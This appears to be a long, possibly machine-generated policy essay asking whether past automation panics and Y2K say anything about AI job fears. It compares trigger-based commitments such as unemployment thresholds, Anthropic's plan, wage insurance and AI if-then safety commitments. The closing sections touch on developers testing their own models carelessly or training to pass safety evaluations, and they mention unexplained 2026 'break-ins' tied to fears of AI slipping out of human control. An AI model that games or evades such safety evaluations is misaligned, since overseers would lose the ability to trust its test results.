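People usually bring up past automation panics to argue that today's fears about AI are mistaken. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026) set Kennedy's 1962 remark about automation beside recent forecasts, including Dario Amodei's warning of 10% to 20% unemployment within five years, and called them "refuted by history". Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

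- Experts have forecast mass unemployment from machines several times before.
- Those forecasts failed.
- The forecasts about AI are of the same kind.
- So they will probably fail too, and the institutions created in response will fade.

History can make a forecast less likely but cannot refute it. *Don't Panic* (Higgins, 2026), a paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, makes the more careful claim that such fears are "usually misplaced".

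Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much the record should count. If someone starts with no idea how often such forecasts fail, and then learns that all n earlier ones did, the chance that the next one also fails is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). For the four modern panics, that is five in six. Using the seven alarms in ITIF's list would raise it to eight in nine, but three of them date from 1962 to 1964 and belong to the same panic. So a person who accepts every premise should still leave about a one in six chance that the alarm is right, which is a large risk for mass unemployment.

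### Did the experts get it wrong?

Experts in the 1960s disagreed about automation. Linus Pauling, one of the most famous signatories of the Triple Revolution memorandum, was a chemist. Heller and Killingsworth argued bitterly about unemployment, but both expected people to keep working, as did the 1966 commission. The memorandum's failed forecast was a minority view, and the majority was roughly right. This helps the sceptics, because most economists today are also calmer than the heads of AI companies.

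Lists of failed predictions are less helpful. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes AI as the latest of many panics, "all of which have proven to be wrong". One of its examples is a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions. CSIS counts this as a false alarm because Covid-19 killed 7 million, but that figure includes only officially confirmed deaths. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in the first two years, so the prediction was not far off.

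Such lists also leave out warnings that came true. In 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that leaded petrol would slowly poison the public. The last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021.

Even the automation forecasts were partly right. In *THE CYBERNATION REVOLUTION*, published in his newsletter Free Systems, the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall calls the experts of 1964 "SUPER wrong" and says there was no urgent job displacement. Hall is right that mass unemployment did not follow, but American farms alone had lost 3.4 million owners and workers since 1947.

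Furman thinks even a repeat of the past would be worrying. In 1975 full-time workers with only a high school education earned over 70% as much as college graduates, but by 2016 they earned just over 50%. He fears that many people will keep their jobs only by accepting lower wages. He also points out that economists' reassurance is about the long run, and that the "short run" could last for decades. If the share of men aged 25 to 54 who are working or looking for work kept falling by nearly 0.2 percentage points a year, it would drop from 89% in 2016 to about 84% thirty years later.

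Furman took slow productivity growth as a sign that the United States had too little automation, and he opposed replacing existing benefits with a basic income. But the estimates he relied on put most of the risk on low-paid workers, with 83% of occupations paying under $20 an hour at high risk, compared with 4% of those paying over $40. The clearest losses so far are among people in their early twenties in the occupations most exposed to AI, so forecasters can be right that some workers will lose but wrong about which ones.

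### Is AI the same kind of technology?

People displaced by earlier machines, or at least their children, found work that machines could not do. In 1979 the first electronic spreadsheet, VisiCalc, did in minutes what had taken teams of accountants days. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that people predicted mass unemployment among bookkeepers. Employers did cut bookkeeping clerks, but once managers could test a budget in minutes, they wanted to test many more, and firms hired more accountants and analysts.

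New tasks would stop replacing lost jobs if AI learned them as quickly as people did. In AEI's *Don't Expect an AI Job Apocalypse* (2026), James Pethokoukis, a persistent optimist, argues from history that AI will bring turbulence but not mass unemployment. A footnote limits the argument to AI that automates particular tasks inside firms, and excludes AI that becomes broadly cheaper and better than people at judgment, adaptation, dealing with others and physical work. Pethokoukis and the pessimists therefore disagree mostly about what AI will be able to do, and past panics offer little evidence about that.

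Pethokoukis also mentions horses. The United States has 6 to 7 million of them, about a third of the number in 1900. Railways took over long-distance haulage in the nineteenth century, yet the number of horses grew because they were needed to cart goods to and from stations. In 1900 a horse dealer could have cited decades of false alarms about horses being replaced, but engines then took over the remaining work.

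Unlike horses, people spend money, vote and like being served by other people. The Inquirer's column notes that home espresso machines have not closed the coffee shops and there are more baristas than ever. That is a good reason to expect some jobs to survive very capable AI, but nobody knows whether there would be enough of them or what they would pay.

Speed matters too, because displaced people need time to find other work. Pethokoukis relies on estimates from Goldman Sachs:

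| How AI spreads | Peak rise in unemployment |
|---|---|
| Over about a decade | A little over 0.5 points, or about one million people |
| Faster, or displacing more labour than past technologies | About 1.2 points |
| Combined downside case | About 2.4 points, or roughly four million people |

The worst case would raise unemployment from November's 4.0% to 6.4%. That is below the 1961 peak but above the rate when Congress passed the 1962 retraining law, so even an optimist's worst case might be enough to make Congress act.

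In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the best reason to expect slow change. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will adapt more slowly and so set the pace. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that adoption lags decades behind invention where mistakes are dangerous. Their example is a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

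Kapoor and his colleagues also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they test for it. In their first trial, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier AI agents wrote. The researchers see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

Slow adaptation protects current workers better than people looking for their first job. A hospital may need ten years to trust a diagnostic tool, but an accounting firm can hire four fewer graduates next spring without reorganising anything. Kapoor and his colleagues also want to remove some of the obstacles, such as slow drug testing. If others do the same in enough industries, adaptation will speed up.

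A third difference is that the people building AI are among those giving the warnings. John Snyder, who made automation equipment, also warned about it in the 1960s, but John Diebold, who advised companies on automation, was calm about it. Developers know more than outsiders about what their next models can do, but not about how a labour market absorbs displaced workers, which is what the mathematician Norbert Wiener got wrong in 1950.

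Critics suspect that AI executives who warn about AI are advertising it, or don't mean what they say. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* pointed out that Amodei expected "powerful AI" within one or two years but thought governments should begin with transparency laws. By November 2026 he was asking for a law to limit the pace of the whole industry, and his company had delayed its own training. This weakens the charge of insincerity, though his warnings could still be wrong.

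### What AI will do and what politicians will do

The argument from history has two separate conclusions, that AI will not cause mass unemployment and that the institutions built to deal with it will fade. The second could be true even if the first is false. Parliament gave the hand-loom weavers almost nothing although their losses were real. The retraining system was mostly serving other people when car workers needed it. Politicians and companies weakened their AI safety commitments before anyone could say whether the danger was real. So it would be a mistake to conclude from a commission's closure that the concerns behind it were unfounded.

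If AI did cause mass unemployment, politicians would probably stay interested, but they could still respond late or aim their response at the wrong people. They might also blame something else, as they did when robots took factory jobs. The response may be stronger this time, partly because many of the people at risk are lawyers, programmers and journalists, who are better placed than farm labourers were to make themselves heard.

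In *The end of work?*, Pethokoukis (2026) doubts that office jobs are about to disappear. But he writes that AI would dominate the 2028 presidential election if it automated most office tasks within 18 months, or if people increasingly felt that self-improving systems were slipping out of human control. The break-ins the following summer made the second condition seem less remote.

Pethokoukis (2026), in *The 1960s Automation Freak-Out*, is less precise about the history than about the politics. He describes today as another time of low unemployment and sharply rising fears, which fits 1965 better than the recession of 1961.

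Comparisons can be useful even when the cases differ considerably. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. It finds that they often use the comparison for purposes that do not require the two to be very similar, such as borrowing concepts, learning what would fail, and making bold proposals respectable. Supporters of a bold AI proposal can, for example, point out that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously discussed giving an international body control of dangerous nuclear work.

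Automation panics can serve the same purposes. The distinction between displacement and technological unemployment is as useful for AI as it was for looms, and the experience with trade assistance is a reason not to make workers prove why they lost their jobs. A majority of senators once voted for the thirty-hour bill, which now sounds extreme. These uses don't depend on AI resembling a power loom. Hatz selected works that already used the nuclear comparison, so her review cannot show how often such comparisons mislead people. She also notes that we cannot rerun history to see what would have happened if someone had chosen differently.

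### The year-2000 bug

A forecast may also fail because people acted on it. The usual example is the year-2000 (Y2K) bug. Many computers stored only the last two digits of the year, so in 2000 they might calculate that a pensioner born in 1930 was minus 30 years old. Experts feared failures in power supplies, banks and air traffic.

The United States spent about $100 billion on Y2K repairs, including $8.5 billion in federal money, and Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste?* puts the worldwide total at $300 billion to $500 billion. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. John Koskinen, who ran the federal effort, describes Y2K in Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* (2020) as a problem with an "immutable deadline".

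The senators who had overseen Y2K preparations concluded in *Y2K Aftermath* (Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, 2000) that the spending had been necessary. But in *The Y2K scare* (2005), the Australian economist John Quiggin judged most of it unproductive or misdirected. His best evidence is that countries that did almost nothing were unaffected (Quiggin, *Mini Y2K on the way*, 2005).

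Comparing countries by how much they prepared for Y2K is the right approach, but the comparison is less clear-cut than it sounds. Britain, Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands spent about as much per person as the United States. Some countries that had done little made hurried repairs in the last two months of 1999 or turned their computers' clocks back. Poorer countries also depended less on computers.

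Y2K also caused more failures than people noticed. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* quotes the committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, saying that many people abroad were too embarrassed to report their failures. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, an error nobody found until May.

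The forecast for chips built into machinery was certainly wrong. Experts had expected 2% to 3% of them to fail, but tests in late 1999 put the figure at 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Repairs cannot explain the difference, because the lower figure came from testing the chips, not from counting breakdowns. The danger to large banks and government payment systems was more believable, since their software did contain the fault. So the warnings probably prevented some serious failures, but also led people to spend a lot of money on equipment that would have worked anyway.

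Neither side of the debate over Y2K spending has much reason to be neutral. Leon Kappelman, who estimated that 80% to 90% of the money was well spent, served on technical committees preparing for Y2K, while Quiggin mocked the scare in print in 1999. Quiggin writes in *Y2K* that hardly anyone has changed their mind in 25 years or done serious research on the question.

Warnings about automation probably did not prevent mass unemployment in the 1960s. The federal retraining programme was far too small to do so, and although the 1964 tax cut did help, Heller advocated it to address weak demand rather than automation.

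AI safety would be harder to judge than Y2K. The bug had a known date and a known repair, and engineers could test a machine by setting its clock forward. Nobody knows when AI might cause a catastrophe, if it ever does, and there is no agreed way to prevent one.

### What a quiet decade would prove

The government publishes the unemployment rate every month, so a prediction of mass joblessness by a certain date can be shown to be wrong, but there is no comparable monthly figure for catastrophic risk. In 2018, for example, Andrew Yang said that self-driving vehicles would put a million truck drivers out of work within a few years (Pethokoukis 2024, *The AI Revolution*), and they did not.

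Suppose one expert thinks AI has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and another thinks the chance is zero. The first would put the chance of ten years without a catastrophe at 82% (0.98^10), and the second at 100%. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right should, after ten such years, give the second only a 55% chance of being right. Yet politicians and newspapers would very likely treat those years as proof that the second expert was right.

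Quiet years with weak models are also little evidence about stronger ones. But sceptics can't test a warning that no number of quiet years would count against, so they are entitled to ask for an earlier sign. The break-ins of 2026 are the best evidence so far because they confirm part of the warning, though nobody died in them.

### Do false alarms weaken later warnings?

The best evidence that automation panics can stand in for AI comes from tornado warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed more people in areas with more false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in false alarms raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. But people in those areas received repeated warnings about the same danger from the same office, and had to decide each time whether to take shelter. Automation panics are decades apart, and different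 people give the warnings.

A failed warning can also damage an unrelated one. In *An echo of Y2K*, Quiggin (2009) noticed that most climate sceptics had gone along with the Y2K preparations, then cited Y2K as a false alarm as soon as January 2000 passed quietly. CSIS and The Washington Times use old forecasts against AI warnings in much the same way. Hall worries about making a failed forecast himself, like those of mass famine in the 1968 book *The Population Bomb*, which still embarrass Stanford. But coding agents also make him feel that this time could be different.

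The public still takes such warnings seriously. After four automation panics, most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Concern about nuclear war has also lasted since 1945, even though there has been no nuclear war. It fell after the 1963 test-ban treaty and rose again in the early 1980s, when about a million people demonstrated in New York. Because the concern kept returning, governments reconsidered proposals that had failed. The Soviet Union rejected international control of nuclear technology in the 1940s, but by 1968 both superpowers supported a treaty to stop the weapons spreading. CSIS, which dismisses nearly every other warning, accepts that the nuclear danger was real and that dismantling weapons reduced it.

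Climate change has held attention for decades as well, even though some of the worst forecasts have not come true. Scientists measure the temperature every year, and it keeps rising. Quiggin complains that governments have still done too little, so lasting concern does not guarantee action.

In both cases people could point to a continuing threat, either nuclear warheads or global warming. In the 1960s, people worried about automation pointed to the unemployment rate, and they lost their best evidence when it fell. Fear of job losses from AI could end the same way if young workers start finding jobs again. Fear of AI catastrophe depends more on what the models can do, so it may last longer.

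## How should commitments be built if the forecast may be late or wrong?

A government that doesn't know whether or when AI will destroy many jobs can still decide now what it would do if that happened. One way is to set a trigger, a measurable condition that automatically starts or stops a policy. Leaders in the automation panics never set one, but in 1970 Congress created one for unemployment in general. The Extended Benefits program, still in force, pays unemployment benefits for longer in states where unemployment is high, without a new vote each time.

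### A trigger at 5%

Suppose Congress had passed a law in 1957 offering displaced workers income support and retraining in any year when unemployment averaged more than 5%. Annual averages from the Bureau of Labor Statistics show when the programme would have run.

| Years | Average unemployment | Programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1958–64 | Between 5.2% and 6.8% | On |
| 1965–70 | Between 3.5% and 4.9% | Off |
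| 1971–72 | 5.9%, then 5.6% | On |
| 1973 | 4.9% | Off |
| 1974–75 | 5.6%, then 8.5% | On |

It would have started in 1958, stopped in 1965, and been running again in the mid-1970s, when factories cut more than 1.5 million jobs in two years. By then the national commission had been closed for eight years, and the retraining system mostly served people on low incomes. Congress would not have needed to notice the new problem or find time to pass a law.

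In 1973 the programme would have closed for twelve months because the rate was a tenth of a point too low, and would have had to find its staff again when it reopened. A law can avoid this by setting separate thresholds for starting and stopping. If the programme started above 5% and stopped only below 4.5%, it would have run without a break from 1958 to 1965 and again from 1971 to 1975. It would also have cost more, because it would have run for 13 of the 18 years instead of 11.

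A fixed unemployment threshold can also go out of date. After 1973, average unemployment did not fall below 5% until 1997, so an emergency programme triggered at 5% would have run for 23 years. Extended Benefits avoids this by normally requiring a state's unemployment to be both high and above its level in recent years. But in a long slump, the recent years also have high unemployment, so a state can stop qualifying. California lost its Extended Benefits in May 2012, when more than 10% of its workforce was still unemployed.

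A trigger can also act too slowly. One that used annual averages would have started the 1958 programme in January 1959. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90% of automation-related job losses happen in the first year of a recession, so a slow trigger could miss the worst of them. Monthly figures are quicker but noisier. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending people money automatically once the three-month average unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. The rate met that condition in July 2024, and no recession followed.

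### Why it would be off today

Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, so a commitment triggered at 5% would not have taken effect, even though employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen about 19% behind that of their peers. In a labour force of about 170 million, the national rate rises from 4% to 5% only when 1.7 million more people are looking for work. Graduates who go back to university or give up looking don't count as unemployed.

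Anthropic (2026) uses this kind of trigger in a plan for the American government, which has three levels of disruption, identified mainly by unemployment. At about 5% unemployment, which it treats as normal, the plan recommends measures that would be useful in almost any future, such as training grants. At about 10%, it recommends longer unemployment benefits, aid for the industries hit hardest, and monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out. The third level is for a lasting fall in the demand for human work.

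Ten per cent is a very high threshold for unemployment. The American rate has not averaged 10% over a full year since 1940, and its highest annual average since the war was 9.7%, in 1982. Anthropic would start monthly payments to young people who cannot find a first job only at this level, so the group with the clearest losses so far would have to wait for a crisis worse than any in 80 years. It would also support government limits on how fast firms replace workers only at this level, and it has a commercial interest in that delay because it sells the technology that would replace them. It also wants officials to watch wages, underemployment and the size of the labour force, but it gives no thresholds for them.

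### Triggers for exposed occupations

A different trigger would start the programme when young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell more than 10% behind their employment in other occupations. By the estimates of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the gap was already 15% in 2025, so the programme would be running now.

It might be running for the wrong reason, since AI may not have caused the whole gap. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* points out that the decline began immediately after ChatGPT appeared. Few employers could have reorganised their work around it that quickly, and the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates at the same time.

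False alarms become more common when officials watch many occupations at once. In a hypothetical case, officials track 200 occupations, AI is destroying jobs in ten of them, and the trigger detects eight. If each of the other 190 has a 5% chance of a similar fall in employment for an unrelated reason, officials should expect nine or ten false alarms, which would be more than half of all the alarms.

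A false alarm does less harm if it triggers income support than if it triggers a tax on automation or a ban on replacing workers. Income support would still go to people who need it, even though they lost work for another reason. A tax or ban would punish firms that did nothing to cause the losses.

An occupational trigger is also easier to manipulate than the unemployment rate. Somebody has to decide which jobs are exposed, and the answer depends heavily on the method, as Frey and Osborne's 47% and the OECD's 9% show. Employers can change job titles, blame AI for layoffs to impress investors, or keep quiet about AI's role if admitting it would cost them money. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) reports that some people already suspect technology companies of "AI washing", or using AI as an excuse for earlier over-hiring.

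People may also act before a trigger is reached. *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* (Mills 2025) proposes a tax on corporate equity that would start once an index of job disruption rose far enough. The timing makes sense because mass job losses would reduce income and payroll tax revenue just as companies that had replaced their workers became more valuable. But a company that saw the index approaching the threshold would have a reason to dismiss people early and lobby to change the formula. China's stock market had a similar problem in January 2016, when regulators began halting trading whenever prices fell by 7%. Traders rushed to sell before the halt, which pushed prices towards it, and regulators dropped the rule after four trading days.

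### Permanent data collection

All of these triggers need data collected before the emergency, because nobody can measure the baseline afterward. The 1966 commission could not say how many people had lost their jobs to machines, partly because it lacked such data.

In January 1984, during the microelectronics panic, the Bureau of Labor Statistics began a useful survey, asking Americans whether they had lost a job because a plant closed, there was too little work, or their employer abolished the position. The survey still runs every two years, though since 1994 it has covered the previous three years instead of five. It does not record whether a machine was responsible, which limits what it can show about automation.

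Anthropic wants new surveys about AI, compulsory reporting by AI companies (including itself), and a small government unit to watch for early signs of trouble. Frazier suggests reporting rules for companies that use AI above a certain scale, and studies that follow workers in affected industries for years. Brookings warns that today's trackers mostly count layoffs in occupations exposed to AI, and these counts are not direct evidence that AI caused the layoffs.

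Governments can neglect or interfere with statistics. During the federal shutdown of October 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics could not survey households, so there is no official unemployment rate for that month. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of the bureau within hours of a weak jobs report. Politicians would have even more reason to interfere if a published number automatically released billions of dollars. A law with such a trigger therefore needs to specify what happens if a figure is missing and who may change the method.

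### Help that is useful anyway

The GI Bill of 1944 is probably the best precedent for preparing ahead. Many officials expected mass unemployment when American soldiers came home from the war. Congress offered veterans cheap loans, money for education, and $20 a week for up to a year if they were out of work. The unemployment did not come, and veterans used less than a fifth of the money set aside for the weekly payments, but the education grants were still valuable. Robusto (2025), in *The Technologist-Economist Disconnect*, counts nearly eight million veterans who received help under the law, and thinks it helped prevent the unemployment people had feared.

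So one part of the law cost little because the forecast failed, and another did not depend on the forecast. *Five places to start on the AI transition* (2026), from the campaign group Economic Security Project, calls for "no-regret ideas" of the second kind.

The Argument applies the same reasoning to unemployment insurance. Since nobody knows which workers AI will hurt, a special AI programme may help the wrong ones. Ordinary benefits reach a laid-off accountant whether the cause was software or a lost client. They also don't require establishing why each worker lost their job, a step that delayed trade assistance.

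But unemployment insurance has its own gaps. According to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, many eligible people never apply because the rules confuse them or the application is too complicated. For others, the benefits replace too little of their pay or end too soon. Applicants also generally need a recent work history, so a graduate who hasn't found a job usually gets nothing.

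A trigger can start a programme on time, but the money will still be late if the office that pays it has outdated software and too few staff. Anthropic notes that during the pandemic, many states' old computer systems could not handle the number of claims and took months to add emergency payments.

Some restrictions on AI also have a purpose apart from saving jobs. In 2025 Illinois banned using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. Brookings attributes some such state laws to concern for consumer safety. Patients would still want a human therapist if unemployment stayed at 4%, so the Illinois law can be justified without an AI jobs crisis. But it protects only a few professions, and people in the office jobs most exposed to AI cannot easily argue that customers would be in danger without them.

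### Finding someone to defend it

Displaced workers have rarely managed to defend the programmes that help them. In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes that unions run a new system of jobless benefits and retraining, so that workers who need help would meet a union and could then organise. Swedish unions grew strong partly by running unemployment insurance.

The plan would require unions to begin where they are weakest. Under 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, and Brookings found that people in the jobs most exposed to AI are the least likely to be members. Opponents would also understand the plan's purpose. In 2007 a new Swedish government raised the fees for the union-run insurance funds, and many people left both the funds and the unions.

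Anthropic instead proposes savings accounts, eventually for every American adult, that people could use to pay for retraining or moving. A benefit that everyone holds is hard to abolish, as Social Security shows. But $1,000 growing at 5% a year would be worth only about $1,630 after ten years, and Anthropic admits that the accounts would not cushion job losses in the near future. Anthropic also suggests that the accounts hold shares in AI companies. Account holders would then gain as those companies became more valuable, so they might be less willing to support rules that hurt the companies' profits.

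### Comparing the proposals

Long before ChatGPT, the economist Robert Litan argued for insurance against lower pay. Brookings (2016) describes his idea of a government payment to laid-off workers who take a job that pays less than their last one. The trade assistance programme ran a small version for workers aged 50 and over, paying half the difference between the old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone who went from $45,000 to $35,000 would get $5,000 a year.

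Anthropic supports wage insurance and cites evidence that the American version pays for itself, because people return to work sooner, draw less in unemployment benefits and pay more income tax. Studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Litan returned to the subject in October 2026 with *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, which estimates the cost of a scheme for workers displaced by AI.

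The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank concerned with inequality, argues in *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (November 2026) that uncertainty about how fast AI will displace workers is no excuse for failing to help people today. On trade assistance, Equitable Growth (2026) asks why politicians who had foreseen the harm from imports still failed to prevent most of it. Trade assistance existed for decades before the surge of imports early this century, so having a programme ready was not enough.

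Brookings sorts the possible responses into four types:

- Brakes slow down the replacement of workers without discouraging AI in general. Laws that require a human to make sensitive decisions are an example.
- Steers influence what workers and employers choose. A government could direct students towards nursing or favour suppliers whose AI helps staff do their jobs.
- Buffers reduce the harm to people who lose out, mainly through income support and training.
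- Shifts change the place of work in people's lives, for example through a shorter working week or a public fund that owns part of the wealth AI creates.

The list is useful because people who argue about AI and jobs are often discussing different problems. Brookings also wants measures that can survive a change of government, such as apprenticeships, which both parties support. But its framework includes no automatic triggers or cost estimates, so a governor with $50 million to spend could not use it to choose a measure.

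| Proposal | What starts it | Who pays, or what it costs | If disruption comes late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litan's wage insurance | A worker's layoff, then a lower-paid job | The government, possibly recovering the cost | Costs little and stays ready |
| Equitable Growth | Nothing, since help should begin now | Higher spending from the start | Still helps people who lose work for other reasons |
| Brookings | Separate decisions by states, employers and Congress | No estimate | Depends on the measure |
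| Anthropic | Unemployment of about 5%, then about 10% | Mostly the government | Accounts and training continue, and most income support waits |
| Mills | An index of job disruption | Owners of corporate equity | Nothing happens until the index rises |

Two more proposals fall between these. Third Way, a centre-left think tank, wants a permanent national minimum unemployment benefit that automatically becomes more generous when layoffs spike, so staff would already be paying claims when an emergency began. *Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025) proposes a system for a future in which nobody knows whether job losses will be brief or permanent. It combines insurance for people changing jobs with a small payment to everyone, which the government could raise if work became scarce for good.

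Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called in The American Prospect (2026) for a tax on AI to pay for a mass employment programme. Revenue would rise as people used more AI, and the programme's income would not depend on yearly votes. But AI use may grow quickly without mass unemployment, leaving Congress with a large fund and less reason to spend it on jobs.

If disruption comes ten years late, the proposals from Third Way, Marinescu and Litan seem most likely to survive, because each would help some people every year and cost much less while unemployment stayed low. Mills's proposal would cost the least to keep, but officials would have had no practice running it.

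### Statutes, orders and end dates

A president can issue an executive order within weeks, and the next president can cancel it in a day, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI. A statute can take years to pass, but opponents then need majorities in both houses and normally the president's signature to repeal it. An order therefore suits a task that needs doing this year, such as telling federal agencies to start collecting data, but a trigger that might not be needed until 2036 has to be in a statute.

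A statute that fixes every detail would be too rigid. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is risky enough for extra duties if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, but it lets the European Commission change that threshold. The Commission can keep up with the technology without a new law, though it could also use this power to weaken the rule.

A sunset clause matters most when legislators do nothing, which is often. Trade assistance lapsed because Congress failed to agree on an extension, without ever voting to abolish it. Even a popular programme is at risk if it needs renewal often enough. If a programme needs renewing every five years and has a 90% chance each time, its chance of getting through six renewals and continuing past year 30 is about 53%.

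Under a scheduled review, by contrast, the law continues unless someone changes it, but officials or experts must report on it at fixed intervals. The danger is that nobody reads the reports. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer worked better because its reports were connected to decisions. Expert panels had to report at least every four years, and governments could tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without ratifying a new treaty. Governments first agreed to halve production of the main chemicals by 1998, and by 1992 they had agreed that rich countries would stop almost entirely by 1996.

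Frazier recommends sunset clauses with regular reviews for AI regulations, because he worries about laws that treat AI as unchanging. This makes sense for restrictions adopted during an alarm, since someone should have to show that they still do more good than harm. It makes less sense for statistics and income support, which cost little in good years and are hard to rebuild in bad ones. Sunset clauses could also be dangerous for rules about rare catastrophes, because the rules would probably expire after several quiet years, when they looked unnecessary.

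### If-then commitments for AI safety

AI companies have a version of the trigger for dangerous models, called an if-then commitment. A developer promises to apply a certain safeguard before going any further if a model turns out to have a certain capability. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, set out the idea in 2024. For example, if a model could guide someone with an ordinary science degree through making a biological weapon, the developer would have to be able to reliably block such requests and protect the model from theft before releasing it.

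People with different forecasts can accept the same rule if it applies only once AI reaches a specified capability. Someone who expects the capability next year thinks the rule will soon save lives, while someone who expects it in 2050 thinks the rule will impose no burden until then. According to the Carnegie Endowment, job forecasts diverge just as sharply because they depend on how fast the technology improves, how quickly firms adopt it and how well workers adapt.

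If a test score triggers safeguards, it must be set low enough that they are ready before the model becomes dangerous. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 100, scores double every four months, the developer tests every six months, and safeguards take two months to install. A model could score just below the trigger on one test and then improve for eight months before the safeguards were ready. Its score would double twice in that time, so the trigger has to be 25. If scores doubled every two months, they would double four times, and the trigger would have to be about 6. Faster progress therefore requires a lower trigger, which means more false alarms.

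Unemployment triggers have an advantage over triggers based on model tests, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics measures the unemployment rate and no employer can alter it. Developers mostly test their own models, and a developer who tests carelessly will find fewer dangers and have fewer safeguards to pay for. An outside body such as Britain's AI Security Institute could do the testing, but it would need access to models before release and enough staff to get the best performance out of them. Keeping the test secret, as America's National Security Agency does with its benchmark, makes it harder for developers to train for it, but also stops anyone else from checking whether the test is any good.

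The developer can usually rewrite the rule too, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done, and California's law leaves the content of safety frameworks to developers. A law could instead let developers tighten their rules at once but require a year's notice or a regulator's approval before a change that loosens a safeguard takes effect.

Competition would still put pressure on any rule that covered only some developers. Anthropic's plan for jobs warns that a company that slows down alone in replacing workers "simply cedes the market to those that do not". The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's own safety promises and is a good argument for writing the trigger into a law that covers every developer.

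### The case against durable rules

Making a commitment last is a good idea only if it is the right one. In 1865 the British Parliament limited steam-powered road vehicles to 4 miles an hour, or 2 in towns, and required someone to walk 60 yards ahead with a red flag. MPs were thinking of heavy steam engines. When inventors built light petrol cars twenty years later, the speed limit still applied to them, and Parliament did not lift it until 1896.

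The 1962 retraining law was also written for the conditions of its time, with a 5% limit on allowance money for people under 22. If Congress had never been able to change that limit, the law would now exclude some of the young people who seem to be losing most from AI.

Anthropic sees a danger in its own proposal of tax credits for firms that keep their workers. The credits make sense in a temporary crisis, but if AI permanently reduced the need for human labour, they would tie people's incomes more closely to disappearing jobs. Anthropic expects to phase out some of its early measures if that happens.

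Solon and Gramm, writing for the conservative Hudson Institute, object to making such commitments at all. They argue that earlier attempts to cushion workers did little for the people who had to change jobs and raised costs for everyone else, and that new safety nets could leave millions of people idle. Phil Gramm is a former Republican senator from Texas with a long record of opposing social spending. The evidence partly supports their argument on retraining, since Barnow and Smith found that it produced poor results for displaced workers.

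The claim that longer benefits encourage idleness is weaker. Anthropic cites studies of the recession that began in 2007 and of the pandemic, which found that longer benefits did little to stop people looking for work. Marinescu reviews research showing that such effects are generally limited, and adds that they would matter less if jobs were permanently scarce, because people would have less work to avoid.

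The examples suggest that governments should be more cautious about making a particular remedy permanent than about making the measurement of a problem permanent. A count of road deaths would have stayed useful after the speed limits for steam engines went out of date. For AI, a law could permanently require independent testing of the most capable models and publication of the results, but leave the thresholds and safeguards easier to change. But if a government can quickly raise a threshold that proves too low, a later government can raise one just as quickly because a company has asked it to.
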